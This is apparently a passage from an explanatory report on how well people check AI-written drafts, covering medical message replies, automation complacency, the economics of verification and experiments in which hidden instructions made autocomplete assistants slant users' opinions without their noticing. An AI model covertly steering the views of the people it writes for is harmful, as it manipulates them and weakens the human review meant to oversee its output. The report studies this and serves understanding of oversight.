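Nearly every doctor in the Medical Economics simulation let at least one error through, but how bad that is depends on how many errors each one faced. Someone who catches 90% of errors and meets ten of them will miss at least one about 65% of the time. Nearly all the doctors could therefore have missed something even with a fairly high catch rate.

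Drafts have also improved since GPT-4. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Drafts from Epic, which makes hospital record software, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from the institution's own systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought they would need less editing. Dangerous drafts are probably rarer now than in the 2024 simulation, but the ratings did not establish that the new drafts were safe, and nobody measured what an editor would do with the bad ones.

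*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* provides counts for individual errors. It followed 30 beginners as they edited AI-written descriptions of short videos for blind viewers. The researchers identified mistakes the model had made, without planting any, and examined what each editor did about them. The editors could check the text against the video at any time.

In an origami tutorial, the draft described a 45-degree turn of the paper when the video showed a 90-degree turn. One of 13 editors fixed it. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft put a circle around the wrong part of a neuron, and two of 15 editors revised the sentence. Editors did notice a more conspicuous error in the origami video, where the draft described a diagonal fold and the video showed a horizontal one.

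These editors deleted 719 descriptions across all the drafts. More than 80% of those repeated a description nearby, and the researchers classed only 19 as untrue.

The study also measured omissions, which is rare. On-screen text in a cooking video called for half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both AI drafts left it out. Of 16 people who wrote their descriptions from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the eight people who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the worse draft did. With groups this small, the gap between writing from scratch and editing the better draft could easily be chance. The gap for the worse draft is less likely to be chance. Its editors had a lot of clutter to remove, which may have left them little attention for what was missing.

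Editing can also introduce errors. One participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although nothing in the video identified the red sauce. A catch rate does not count mistakes like this, so it somewhat overstates the quality of the final text.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with a tool that offered up to five possible continuations whenever the writer pressed Tab. They planted spelling or grammar mistakes that anyone fluent in English could see in 40% of the suggestions. Before starting, half the writers watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool, and the rest watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked.

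Flawed suggestions made up 14.6% of those accepted by people who saw the short video and 22.6% of those accepted by people who saw the longer one, compared with the 40% expected if they had chosen at random. Both groups therefore screened the suggestions fairly well but let some errors through. All the participants noticed that the tool made mistakes. Some told interviewers they had accepted a flawed suggestion and then repaired it, so the share of errors left in the letters was lower than these figures.

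Rismani and colleagues expected the explanation to help, but the people who received it accepted more errors and wrote letters with more language mistakes per word, perhaps because understanding the tool made them trust it more. The evidence that the explanation did harm is weak. If the videos made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 14.6% and 22.6% would still occur about 8% of the time. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction, with 22% flawed after the short video and 11% after the long one. The short-video group also happened to include more native English speakers, and once the researchers adjusted for this, neither of their measures of accepted errors differed significantly between the groups. The safer conclusion is that the explanation did not visibly improve people's checking.

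### Where review does well

*For the record* reports that clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. If those percentages are shares of notes, review removed such errors from about 88% of the notes that had them, a better result than any in the experiments on wrong advice.

*For the record* does not state who did the reviewing, which affects how widely its figures apply. Hospitals have long employed professional transcriptionists to correct dictated text against the recording. If they did the reviewing, the 88% reflects what a trained person can do with the source available and no other job to attend to. A doctor who reads drafts between patients might do much worse.

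Dictation errors are also easier to catch for the person who spoke the words. In an example from the same review, speech-recognition software changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. The sentence reads well, but an orthodontist who has just said "16 hours" knows what it should say. Anna's doctor had said nothing about the dose before the model drafted "once a day", so there was no earlier wording to compare it with. Ambient scribes fall between these cases, since the doctor took part in the conversation but did not compose the note, and the most common fault in the UC Davis drafts was an omission.

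Hu and colleagues summarise a comparison involving 13 retina specialists, which suggests that an expert with an AI draft can do better than the expert or the AI alone. The researchers wrote 21 questions like the ones patients send, and collected answers from five chatbots, from specialists, and from specialists working with GPT-4. The answers that specialists produced with GPT-4 scored best for overall quality and second for empathy, behind GPT-3.5. They also took less time than answers that specialists wrote alone.

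This is good evidence that experts can improve a draft, but weaker evidence that they catch dangerous errors. If a specialist makes 20 answers slightly better and leaves a lethal dose in the twenty-first, the average score may still go up. GPT-4's own answers were about as safe as the specialists' in this test, so there may have been few serious errors to find.

Doctors don't simply copy a model's output. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The trial did not establish why access helped so little. The physicians may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions, but they would have scored higher if they had copied its answers uncritically.

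### Why the results differ so much

The UC Davis notes would be expected to contain about 51 serious errors. Editors who caught 88% of them would leave six in the record, while editors who caught 45%, which is how often the most experienced radiologists were right when given wrong suggestions, would leave 28.

| Study | Who checked | What they could check against | Type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
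| Qazi trial | 44 physicians with AI training | Case description and references | Wrong diagnostic advice | Top diagnosis right in 76% of cases, against 91% with sound advice |
| Dratsch experiment | 27 radiologists | The mammogram | Wrong category | 20% to 46% right under wrong suggestions |
| Chen and colleagues | Six radiation oncologists | Invented patient record and question | Often misjudged urgency | Edited replies resembled the drafts |
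| *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* | 30 beginners | The video | Wrong angle, misplaced label | Fixed by 1 of 13 and revised by 2 of 15 |
| Rismani and colleagues | 48 writers | Their own English | Spelling and grammar | 15% to 23% of accepted suggestions flawed, against 40% by chance |
| Speech-recognition review | Unspecified reviewers | Possibly the recording | Misheard words | Significant errors cut from 63.6% to 7.8% |
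| Retina comparison | Retina specialists | Their own expertise | Whatever GPT-4 got wrong | Best overall quality |

Expertise accounts for some of the difference. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. But even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in most of these cases, while people with no special training avoided most of the misspelled suggestions for their cover letters.

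Access to the facts doesn't explain much by itself, since the beginners had the video and the radiologists had the image. The amount of work it takes to use the facts seems to matter more. An orthodontist only has to remember what she said, while an editor correcting the origami draft had to suspect the number was wrong, replay the clip and estimate an angle. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, which fits this pattern.

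The type of error matters for much the same reason. Editors can see a misspelling on the page, and they can spot a wrong dose if they know the right one, but nothing in the draft shows them what it has left out. On this evidence, Anna's doctor has a decent chance of catching "once a day", because most doctors who prescribe methotrexate know that patients take it weekly. She is more likely to miss the omission of trimethoprim, especially if she reads the cheerful draft before she has read Anna's message closely.

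The effect of real stakes is less clear. The electrocardiogram study took place in ordinary care, and its catch rate of about 75% is high compared with the experiments. Clinicians may check more carefully when a real patient could suffer, or the task may have been easier because they had the tracing in front of them and only one reading to check. Most of these experiments also left out the interruptions and competing tasks of real work.

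The experiments also contained far more errors than a good tool makes. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of Dratsch's test images, 40% of the cover-letter tool's continuations were flawed, and half the cases in one arm of the Qazi trial had planted mistakes. A doctor whose last 50 drafts were fine has much less reason to look for errors than someone who has just seen three, so she may catch fewer of them than the people in these studies did.

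## Why do capable people miss errors, and do better drafts make it worse?

Capable people miss errors mainly because a bad draft can read just as well as a good one, and telling them apart takes time and facts they may not have. Better drafts probably make people check less. The final text usually still improves, since there are fewer errors to miss, but less than it would if people kept checking as carefully.

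### When errors are rare

People monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable, and may become less vigilant over time. AHRQ calls this automation complacency.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each screened 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so every applicant had a known test score. Some recruiters worked alone. Others saw recommendations from an AI tool and were told it was right either about 85% or about 75% of the time. Compared with recruiters who worked alone, who spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the less accurate tool spent ten seconds longer and those with the more accurate tool spent about a second less. People seem to look harder when they expect mistakes.

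The evidence that this made their decisions better is much weaker. Recruiters were right about 75.4% of the time with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one, a gap that could easily be chance. The only evidence of a benefit from the weaker tool came from a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, and that result was borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He adds that the better tool would have scored 85% on its own, so the recruiters lowered its accuracy by overruling it.

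Other experiments also suggest that people can trust AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky gave people an AI's estimate and paid them to judge whether statements were true. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm to their accuracy. Giving their own impressions too much weight did more harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

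This evidence counts against the idea that people simply defer to machines, but a person who distrusts good output can still fail to notice when output is wrong.

### Text that reads well

A language model writes false statements in the same coherent prose as true ones. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema et al., 2025) argues that this makes errors seem authoritative and encourages people to rely on them. Polish is a much poorer sign of care in a model's writing than in a person's, where it is at least a rough one, because someone who took trouble over the sentences may also have taken trouble over the facts.

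Passerini and colleagues make an argument but don't test it with an experiment. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports an experiment that comes closer to testing it. The researchers asked 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, to each edit three abstracts for published papers. Some edited the original human-written abstracts, while others edited abstracts that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. In each group, the researchers told some editors where the text came from and told the rest nothing about its source.

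Everyone could check their abstracts against the extracts on screen. They also had a financial reason to do the job properly, since they earned 15 dollars for taking part and another 15 if one of their abstracts, picked at random, was accepted by at least two of three reviewers. The table shows the average number of characters they changed per abstract.

| Who wrote the abstract | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
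|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 310 | 248 |
| GPT-4o | 245 | 211 |

When editors didn't know who or what had written an abstract, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, at an average of 73 out of 100 against 68. Editors who rated an abstract as more readable tended to change less of it and were more confident in the result. But readability is probably only part of the explanation, because when the researchers looked at the AI abstracts alone and adjusted for other factors, readability no longer predicted how much editors changed.

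One might expect people to edit more heavily once they know that a machine wrote the text. They didn't. Editing of the AI abstracts fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Editing of the human abstracts fell further, perhaps out of respect for their authors, and the remaining gap between the two was no longer statistically significant. So the two kinds of text converged because people left the human abstracts alone, and not because they became more suspicious of the AI ones. (The paper's conclusion states that AI abstracts received more editing after disclosure, but its own averages show the opposite.)

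Editors with doctorates reversed the pattern in the hidden condition and changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Experience may help people notice problems in smooth prose, or experienced researchers may just have firmer views on how an abstract should sound.

The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show that readable text hides mistakes. Lighter editing may even have been the right choice, since reviewers accepted similar shares of the edited AI abstracts (71%) and the edited human ones (73%) with the source hidden. But the results suggest that people decide how much work a text needs partly from how it reads. That is a sensible way to fix clumsy writing, but it doesn't help them catch a wrong dose in a clear sentence.

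### What the draft leaves out

An editor who anchors on a draft may never question what the reply is about, as with Anna's refill note. AHRQ warns of functional fixedness (difficulty thinking past the most obvious solution) and of confirmation bias, which leads people to examine an output less closely when it agrees with what they already suspect. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports interviews with six of its editors. Those who had not known an abstract's source mostly corrected grammar and tenses and rarely changed the structure. Six interviews are thin evidence, but they fit the earlier finding that doctors' edited replies stayed close to GPT-4's drafts.

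*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a strict way to measure this kind of influence. Each person judges a case before seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers count how often a correct judgement then becomes a wrong one. Most people who edit drafts never make that first judgement. Anna's doctor would probably have noticed that the draft lacked a warning about the antibiotic if she had already decided to give one, but she had no earlier decision to compare the draft with.

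Omissions are especially likely when a model sticks closely to its task. Anna asked how to take her tablets, and the draft answers that question. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model given a specific task may leave out a danger it would otherwise report, and that a person who trusts the model is unlikely to notice the danger on their own. The claim about people is a prediction based on older research on automation, and the paper did not measure it.

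Tiredness and trust may not be the only reasons omissions are hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it, and had a range of AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. AI systems don't get tired, but they may miss omissions for different reasons than people do. The study also doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so this is only weak evidence about human editors.

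### Facts the editor doesn't have

Passerini and colleagues describe a paradox in which a person must already know the correct answer to reliably avoid being misled. People easily spot nonsense on subjects they know well, but are more likely to miss it on others. Requiring prior knowledge of the answer is a little too strong for editing, because an editor can look things up, but she has to suspect an error first, and looking takes effort. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

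AI drafting may reduce what the editor knows. AHRQ notes that people remember information better when they produced it themselves, so a doctor who relies on a scribe may recall less about her patients than if she had written the notes. If an AI scribe writes up Anna's next visit, her doctor may remember less than she used to when she checks a drafted reply from memory three months later. If the doctor opens the chart instead, she will be checking the reply against a note that AI also drafted.

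### Fewer errors and a weaker check

The share of final texts with an error depends on both the model and the editor:

*surviving errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

If, for illustration, 5% of drafts contain a serious error and the editor catches half of these errors, 2.5% of the final texts still have one. If a better model makes such errors in only 1% of drafts, and the editor, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches a tenth of them, 0.9% of the final texts still have one.

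Over 10,000 drafts, the errors that reach readers fall from 250 to 90, so readers are better off. But the editor now removes only 10 errors, down from 250, so the human check has nearly disappeared. If she had kept catching half of the errors, only 50 would have reached readers.

Better drafts can also make the final text worse. If the new model's error rate were 3% instead of 1%, and the editor's catch rate still fell to 10%, 2.7% of texts would have an error, slightly more than before. But an editor who catches half the errors can at worst stop catching any, which doubles the share that survives, so a new model that cuts errors by more than half will improve the final text even if nobody reads the drafts. A modest improvement in the model is most dangerous where people were checking well. For an editor who catches 88% of errors, as the reviewers of dictated notes seem to have done, the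 model would have to cut errors by more than 88% to guarantee a better final text.

The catch rate can fall even when people are neither lazy nor biased. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who knows the true error rate and checks only as long as it is worth the time. Each extra minute has some chance of finding any remaining error. In Lijo's example, finding an error that is present takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it means someone loses 600 minutes later. The worker should stop when the chance that an error remains falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, because beyond that point another minute of checking saves less than a minute on average.

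That stopping point is the same however good the drafts are. At a 5% error rate, the worker checks for about nine minutes and catches 83% of the errors. At 1%, she checks for less than a minute and catches 15%. In both cases, about 0.85% of the final texts have an error. The better model saves her eight minutes a draft without making the final text more accurate. The text improves only when the model's own error rate drops below 0.85%, and by then she has stopped checking altogether. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people search, and the share of final texts with an error changes a little under other assumptions. But the result shows that one would expect even a sensible person's catch rate to fall as drafts improve.

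### Who pays for the check

As drafts improve, checking them can cost more than it saves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that checking a draft costs 2 dollars of someone's time and finds 60% of errors, and that each missed error costs 200 dollars. When 5% of drafts are wrong, the average check prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 dollars of losses. When 1% are wrong, it prevents only 1.20 dollars, which is less than the check costs. The break-even error rate is about 1.7%.

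This assumes that whoever pays for the check also pays for the errors. Suppose the company sending the text bears only 20 of the 200 dollars, in refunds and complaints, and the reader bears the other 180. At a 5% error rate, a check saves the company 60 cents on average but costs it 2 dollars, so the company will skip it, even though it would save the reader 5.40 dollars. The company would start checking only if more than one draft in six were wrong. If the reader bears the whole loss, the company loses money by checking at any error rate.

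*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same conflict between a worker and an employer. The worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. Having the AI never makes the worker worse off, since she can always ignore it. But it can make the employer worse off, because the worker saves effort while the employer bears more of the loss if the task fails. Nobody in the model is biased or mistaken about how good the AI is.

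The model also predicts that a slight difference in two workers' ability to find errors may lead one to check the AI's work and the other to pass it on unchecked. Workers who are good at checking become more valuable to the employer once they have AI, while some of the others become less valuable. This result is theoretical, so it shows that such losses are possible but not how common they are.

Some evidence suggests that people catch more errors when they have a stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that found none all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found bias used online crowd workers, who knew little about the task and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive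 to review explains much of the bias in earlier research. Expertise could also explain it, since the people with a stake also knew the subject. Anna's doctor has both a stake and expertise, so there is reason to expect her to catch more errors than an agent clearing a queue of customer emails.

### Is it reasonable to stop checking?

If a check takes more effort than it saves, skipping it seems sensible, and calling that automation bias seems unfair. The fact-checking experiment is the best evidence for this view. Using GPT-4o, Agarwal and colleagues found that the most accurate arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and sent only the uncertain statements to people. In a 2026 revision, they estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the best combination of human and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

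Skipping the check is probably reasonable for a lot of everyday writing. If an email confirming a meeting gives the wrong room once in 500 times, the recipient will ask, and nobody needs to spend a minute checking each of the other 499. This reasoning holds when errors do little harm and are easy to fix, and when the person who skips the check has to deal with them.

It also requires someone to know the error rate. By Lijo's rule, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below a given threshold after auditing about three divided by that threshold drafts and finding no errors. For the break-even rate of 1.7%, that is about 180 drafts, which a hospital could easily audit. Agarwal and colleagues had a further advantage, because their AI attached an accurate probability to each statement. An ordinary email draft has no such probabilities, so the editor can't tell which drafts are safe to skip.

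The case for skipping checks fails when errors are rare but very severe, such as a draft that lists methotrexate as a daily dose instead of a weekly one. Suppose one draft in 10,000 has an error that does a million dollars' worth of harm. A 2-dollar check that finds 60% of such errors prevents an average of 60 dollars of harm per draft. Even if boredom cuts the catch rate to 10%, the check still prevents 10 dollars of harm. But an editor who has handled 2,000 of these drafts has about an 82% chance of never having met the error. Checking will then seem to her like a waste of time, though by Lijo's rule she would need around 900,000 clean audits to show that it is.

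It also fails when many people receive the same error. If a model often writes "once a day" for methotrexate, the mistake will turn up in many clinics. Suppose 50 doctors each get such a draft, and each has a 10% chance of noticing the error. The chance that at least one notices is more than 99%, and if she reports it, the supplier can fix it for everyone. But nearly all of that benefit goes to other doctors' patients, so each doctor has little reason to count it when deciding whether to check. If all 50 reasonably decide not to check, nobody finds the error. The calculation in the fact-checking experiment leaves this out, since it treats each case as independent and every mistake as equally bad.

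Finally, an organisation may underestimate its error rate because it counts only the errors that its editors correct. In the earlier example, the error rate fell from 5% with the old model to 1% with the new one, a fivefold improvement. But the share of drafts in which editors corrected errors fell from 2.5% to 0.1%, which makes the drafts look 25 times better, because the editors were also paying less attention. A manager who sees 0.1% will conclude that checking is hardly worth the time, the editors will check even less, and the figure will fall again.

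Lijo tested the effect of a tenfold underestimate like this on AI reviewers instead of people. The reviewers checked drafts of short financial briefs, 30% of which had a wrong figure. When Lijo gave them the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told them the rate was 3%, most of them checked nothing, and 22.5% of the final briefs had a wrong figure. The reviewers corrected the error every time they looked up a line that exposed it, so all the misses came from reviews that didn't look one up.

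## Do one-sided suggestions change what writers believe?

People who write about a public issue with an autocomplete assistant that favours one side report opinions closer to that side afterwards, at least for a few minutes, and most of them consider the suggestions balanced. This is a problem for oversight because people often check a text against their own opinion. A doctor can check a drafted dose against the chart, which the model doesn't change, but someone checking an argument relies mainly on her own judgement, which writing with the assistant may already have changed. Nearly all the evidence comes from assistants that researchers deliberately made one-sided, though, and an ordinary assistant may have little or no effect.

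### Is social media good for society?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the US whether social media is good for society. They were to answer in a post of at least five sentences on a mock Reddit page. About a third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested the next sentence or two whenever they paused. The researchers used hidden instructions to make its suggestions favorable to social media for one group and critical of it for the other.

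With only one instruction to favor a side, the model's suggestions still followed the writer when the writer argued strongly for the other side. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. After that, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side.

Independent judges then classified what people had written. Compared with people writing alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains some of this, since the effect was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But the assistant clearly influenced the slower writers too, even though four minutes is plenty of time to write five sentences.

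In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People's opinions changed much less than their posts did. The survey answers moved by about 0.2 standard deviations and the posts by about 0.5 (a standard deviation is a typical amount by which people differ from the average).

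Jakesch and colleagues also asked people, at the end, what they had thought before taking part. Because people were assigned assistants at random, the groups should have given about the same answers, but the assistants had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people apparently misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to the one the assistant had just helped them write.

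Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that the team repeated the experiment on another topic and again found an effect, so the general claim does not rest on a single topic.

### Testing, fracking and the death penalty

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They preregistered both, committing to a plan before collecting the data.

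In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. The third group had no autocomplete but read a list of AI-written arguments for testing before starting.

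Afterwards everyone rated their opinion from 1 for no to 5 for yes, with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the view the autocomplete suggestions favored than those who wrote alone. People who had only read the list of arguments moved less.

The second experiment measured how each person's opinion changed. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on the death penalty and modified organisms and conservative on felons' voting and fracking, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Someone who typed "In my view" in an essay on the death penalty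 might see a continuation calling for abolition because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier opinion towards the assistant's side, whether it was liberal or conservative, while people who wrote alone did not move.

About 30% of the autocomplete users in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* both report that these participants' opinions shifted too. If so, an editor who deletes every suggestion may still be affected by having read them. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could just mean that the average still moved with them included, and neither article gives a separate figure for them. They also chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed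 from the control group from the start. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that was true here too, the rejecters probably began further from the assistant's side, and a simple comparison with the control group would understate how far they moved.

Few people noticed the slant. Roughly three-quarters of those with AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues found that only 10% of people noticed the imbalance when the suggestions matched their own opinion, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted it. Editors are therefore less likely to notice a slant toward views they already hold.

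### Warnings

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach detectably changed how far opinions moved. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

Accounts of the warning's wording differ a little. Science News compares it to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which most people have learned to ignore. In a Cornell University release carried by Neuroscience News, senior author Mor Naaman described a stronger warning, saying the team told people to be careful because the AI was going to be biased, or had been. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because its roughly 1,100 participants were spread over four topics and several groups. The result is good evidence that a warning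 doesn't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

A warning might fail because people can correct for an influence only if they know roughly how far it has moved them. They may see nothing to correct because the suggestions seem balanced, or they may misremember their earlier opinion and so be unable to tell how much it has changed. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each suggestion as the person writes, but these experiments didn't test that.

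### Judging ideas instead of having them

*Reactive Writers* suggests how this happens. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant, then played each session back and asked them what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the Jakesch experiment. That analysis explains the earlier result in more detail but doesn't confirm it with new data.

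People writing alone usually start by searching their memory for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared a second or two after the writer stopped typing, often while they were still working out the next sentence. The writer read it and considered whether they agreed. One writer explained that "it takes more effort for me to come up with it myself". If the suggestion seemed right, or at least not wrong, the writer usually accepted it, then changed a word or added a personal example but tended to keep the main idea.

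Checking only whether each suggestion seems right is weak oversight, because a person may agree with many statements about social media that they would never have thought of making. One participant had planned to write mostly about its benefits but accepted a series of suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Each decision was reasonable, but the essay became critical because the assistant had supplied only criticisms. Another participant said the suggestions had led them to think less about the advantages.

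A third noticed that the text had drifted from a neutral position but didn't mind, reasoning that they could later delete anything they disagreed with. But being able to delete a sentence doesn't help writers notice arguments that never occurred to them.

The session logs fit this account. On average, about 31% of the text came from the assistant, but people using it finished only about 7.5% sooner than those writing alone, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. The odds that someone wrote about a topic in their own words were 65% higher if they had seen at least one suggestion on it. This might explain how suggestions could affect people who accept none of them. Some writers who disagreed with a suggestion argued against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

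The 65% figure doesn't prove that the suggestions gave people their topics, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has typed, and someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. *Reactive Writers* acknowledges that its analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because people were randomly assigned an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

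It is less clear why writing this way would change an opinion. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer what they think partly from what they wrote. Or the assistant's arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey. The experiments were not designed to distinguish among these explanations.

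### When the editor's standard moves

Suppose Maria, an official in a school district, is writing a recommendation on whether to keep a standardized test, and her office's AI assistant suggests text that favours testing. A month ago she would have objected to the claim that tests are the fairest way to compare pupils, but after half an hour of writing with the assistant, the claim seems about right to her. She rereads the recommendation slowly, agrees with all of it and signs.

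Maria read every word and had the time and authority to change the text, but her check was still weaker than it looks. Her agreement is useful evidence about the recommendation only if she would probably have disagreed with a bad one, and the assistant has made her less likely to disagree.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the claims the assistant offers are sound. On her own, Maria would accept 80% of the sound claims and 30% of the unsound ones, so a claim she accepted would be sound about 73% of the time. After writing with the assistant, she accepts 90% of the sound claims and 60% of the unsound ones, so a claim she accepts is sound only 60% of the time. That is not much better than the 50% she would get by accepting everything. Her approval is still some evidence that a claim is sound, but weaker evidence than her employer or a reader would assume.

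This differs from anchoring because an anchored editor might still judge the draft correctly if she stepped back, whereas Maria steps back and still agrees with it.

If Maria sincerely agrees with the recommendation, it expresses her opinion, even if the assistant influenced her. People often change their minds while writing, and the result is still theirs. But the district wanted Maria to review the text because it expected her judgement to be independent of the assistant's. If the assistant has shaped her judgement, her review gives the district less of the independent check it wanted.

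The argument doesn't apply equally to everything an editor checks. Anna's doctor can check her methotrexate dose against the chart, but must judge whether her bladder infection calls for a phone call today, and a draft that treats it as not urgent might shift that judgement. None of these experiments tested clinical judgements, and doctors may hold firmer views on urgency than most people do on fracking.

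The experiments also studied people who had suggestions from the first sentence they wrote. Approving a finished draft is closer to reading the list of arguments in favor of testing, which changed people's views less than the suggestions did. A whole draft is harder to fact-check than a short suggestion, but it may change the editor's mind less.

### Would an ordinary assistant do this?

The most serious weakness of this evidence is that Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the model a strong slant. They wanted to find out what such a tool could do, and they needed two hidden instructions to keep the model from following the writer's own argument. An ordinary autocomplete tool has no such instructions and may mostly help people say what they already think.

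Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested the difference directly, though in conversations with a chatbot. They had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For most proposals, a participant chatted with a model for three minutes and then chose to support or oppose the proposal. In some chats the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, and in others only to stay on topic. For each issue, they picked models that had leaned clearly one way in earlier tests.

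When the models were not told to argue a side, they had no detectable effect. The estimated shift was 0.2 percentage points in the wrong direction, and the researchers could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Telling the models to argue a side added 10.6 points.

*Hidden Persuaders* (2024), another study of chatbots, is less reassuring. It found that models consistently expressed pro-Biden views in conversations about the US election and that voters leaned more towards Biden after five exchanges. The paper acknowledges that it can't identify which features of the models caused the change. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the same models with and without instructions to argue and included a group that didn't chat at all, so their result deserves more weight. But that result also comes from chats, and a mild slant could matter more when it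 appears in the middle of a sentence someone is writing.

Ordinary models sometimes produce one-sided text when asked to help with writing. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six of them on 107 neutrally worded issues from the Swedish election. GPT's text was mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues. At least half of Grok's responses supported the proposition on 50 issues, and the same was true of DeepSeek's on 38. No model's responses mostly opposed the proposition on any issue. How one-sided the help is therefore depends a good deal on which model a person uses. The figures don't show a lean to the left or right, because the propositions pointed in different political directions.

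An assistant can also push people towards having no position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) let people use an ordinary model for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common with heavy use. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm view may have relied on it more. The result is also about their essays, not their beliefs.

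So the objection largely stands. The experiments show that a strongly one-sided assistant can change opinions, but not that the autocomplete in an ordinary email program does. They matter most where someone has a reason to add a slant. Jakesch and colleagues needed only a couple of short instructions, which users never saw, to slant their assistant, and a company could do the same to the one its staff use to write product advice or answer complaints.

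### New belief, echo or good reasons?

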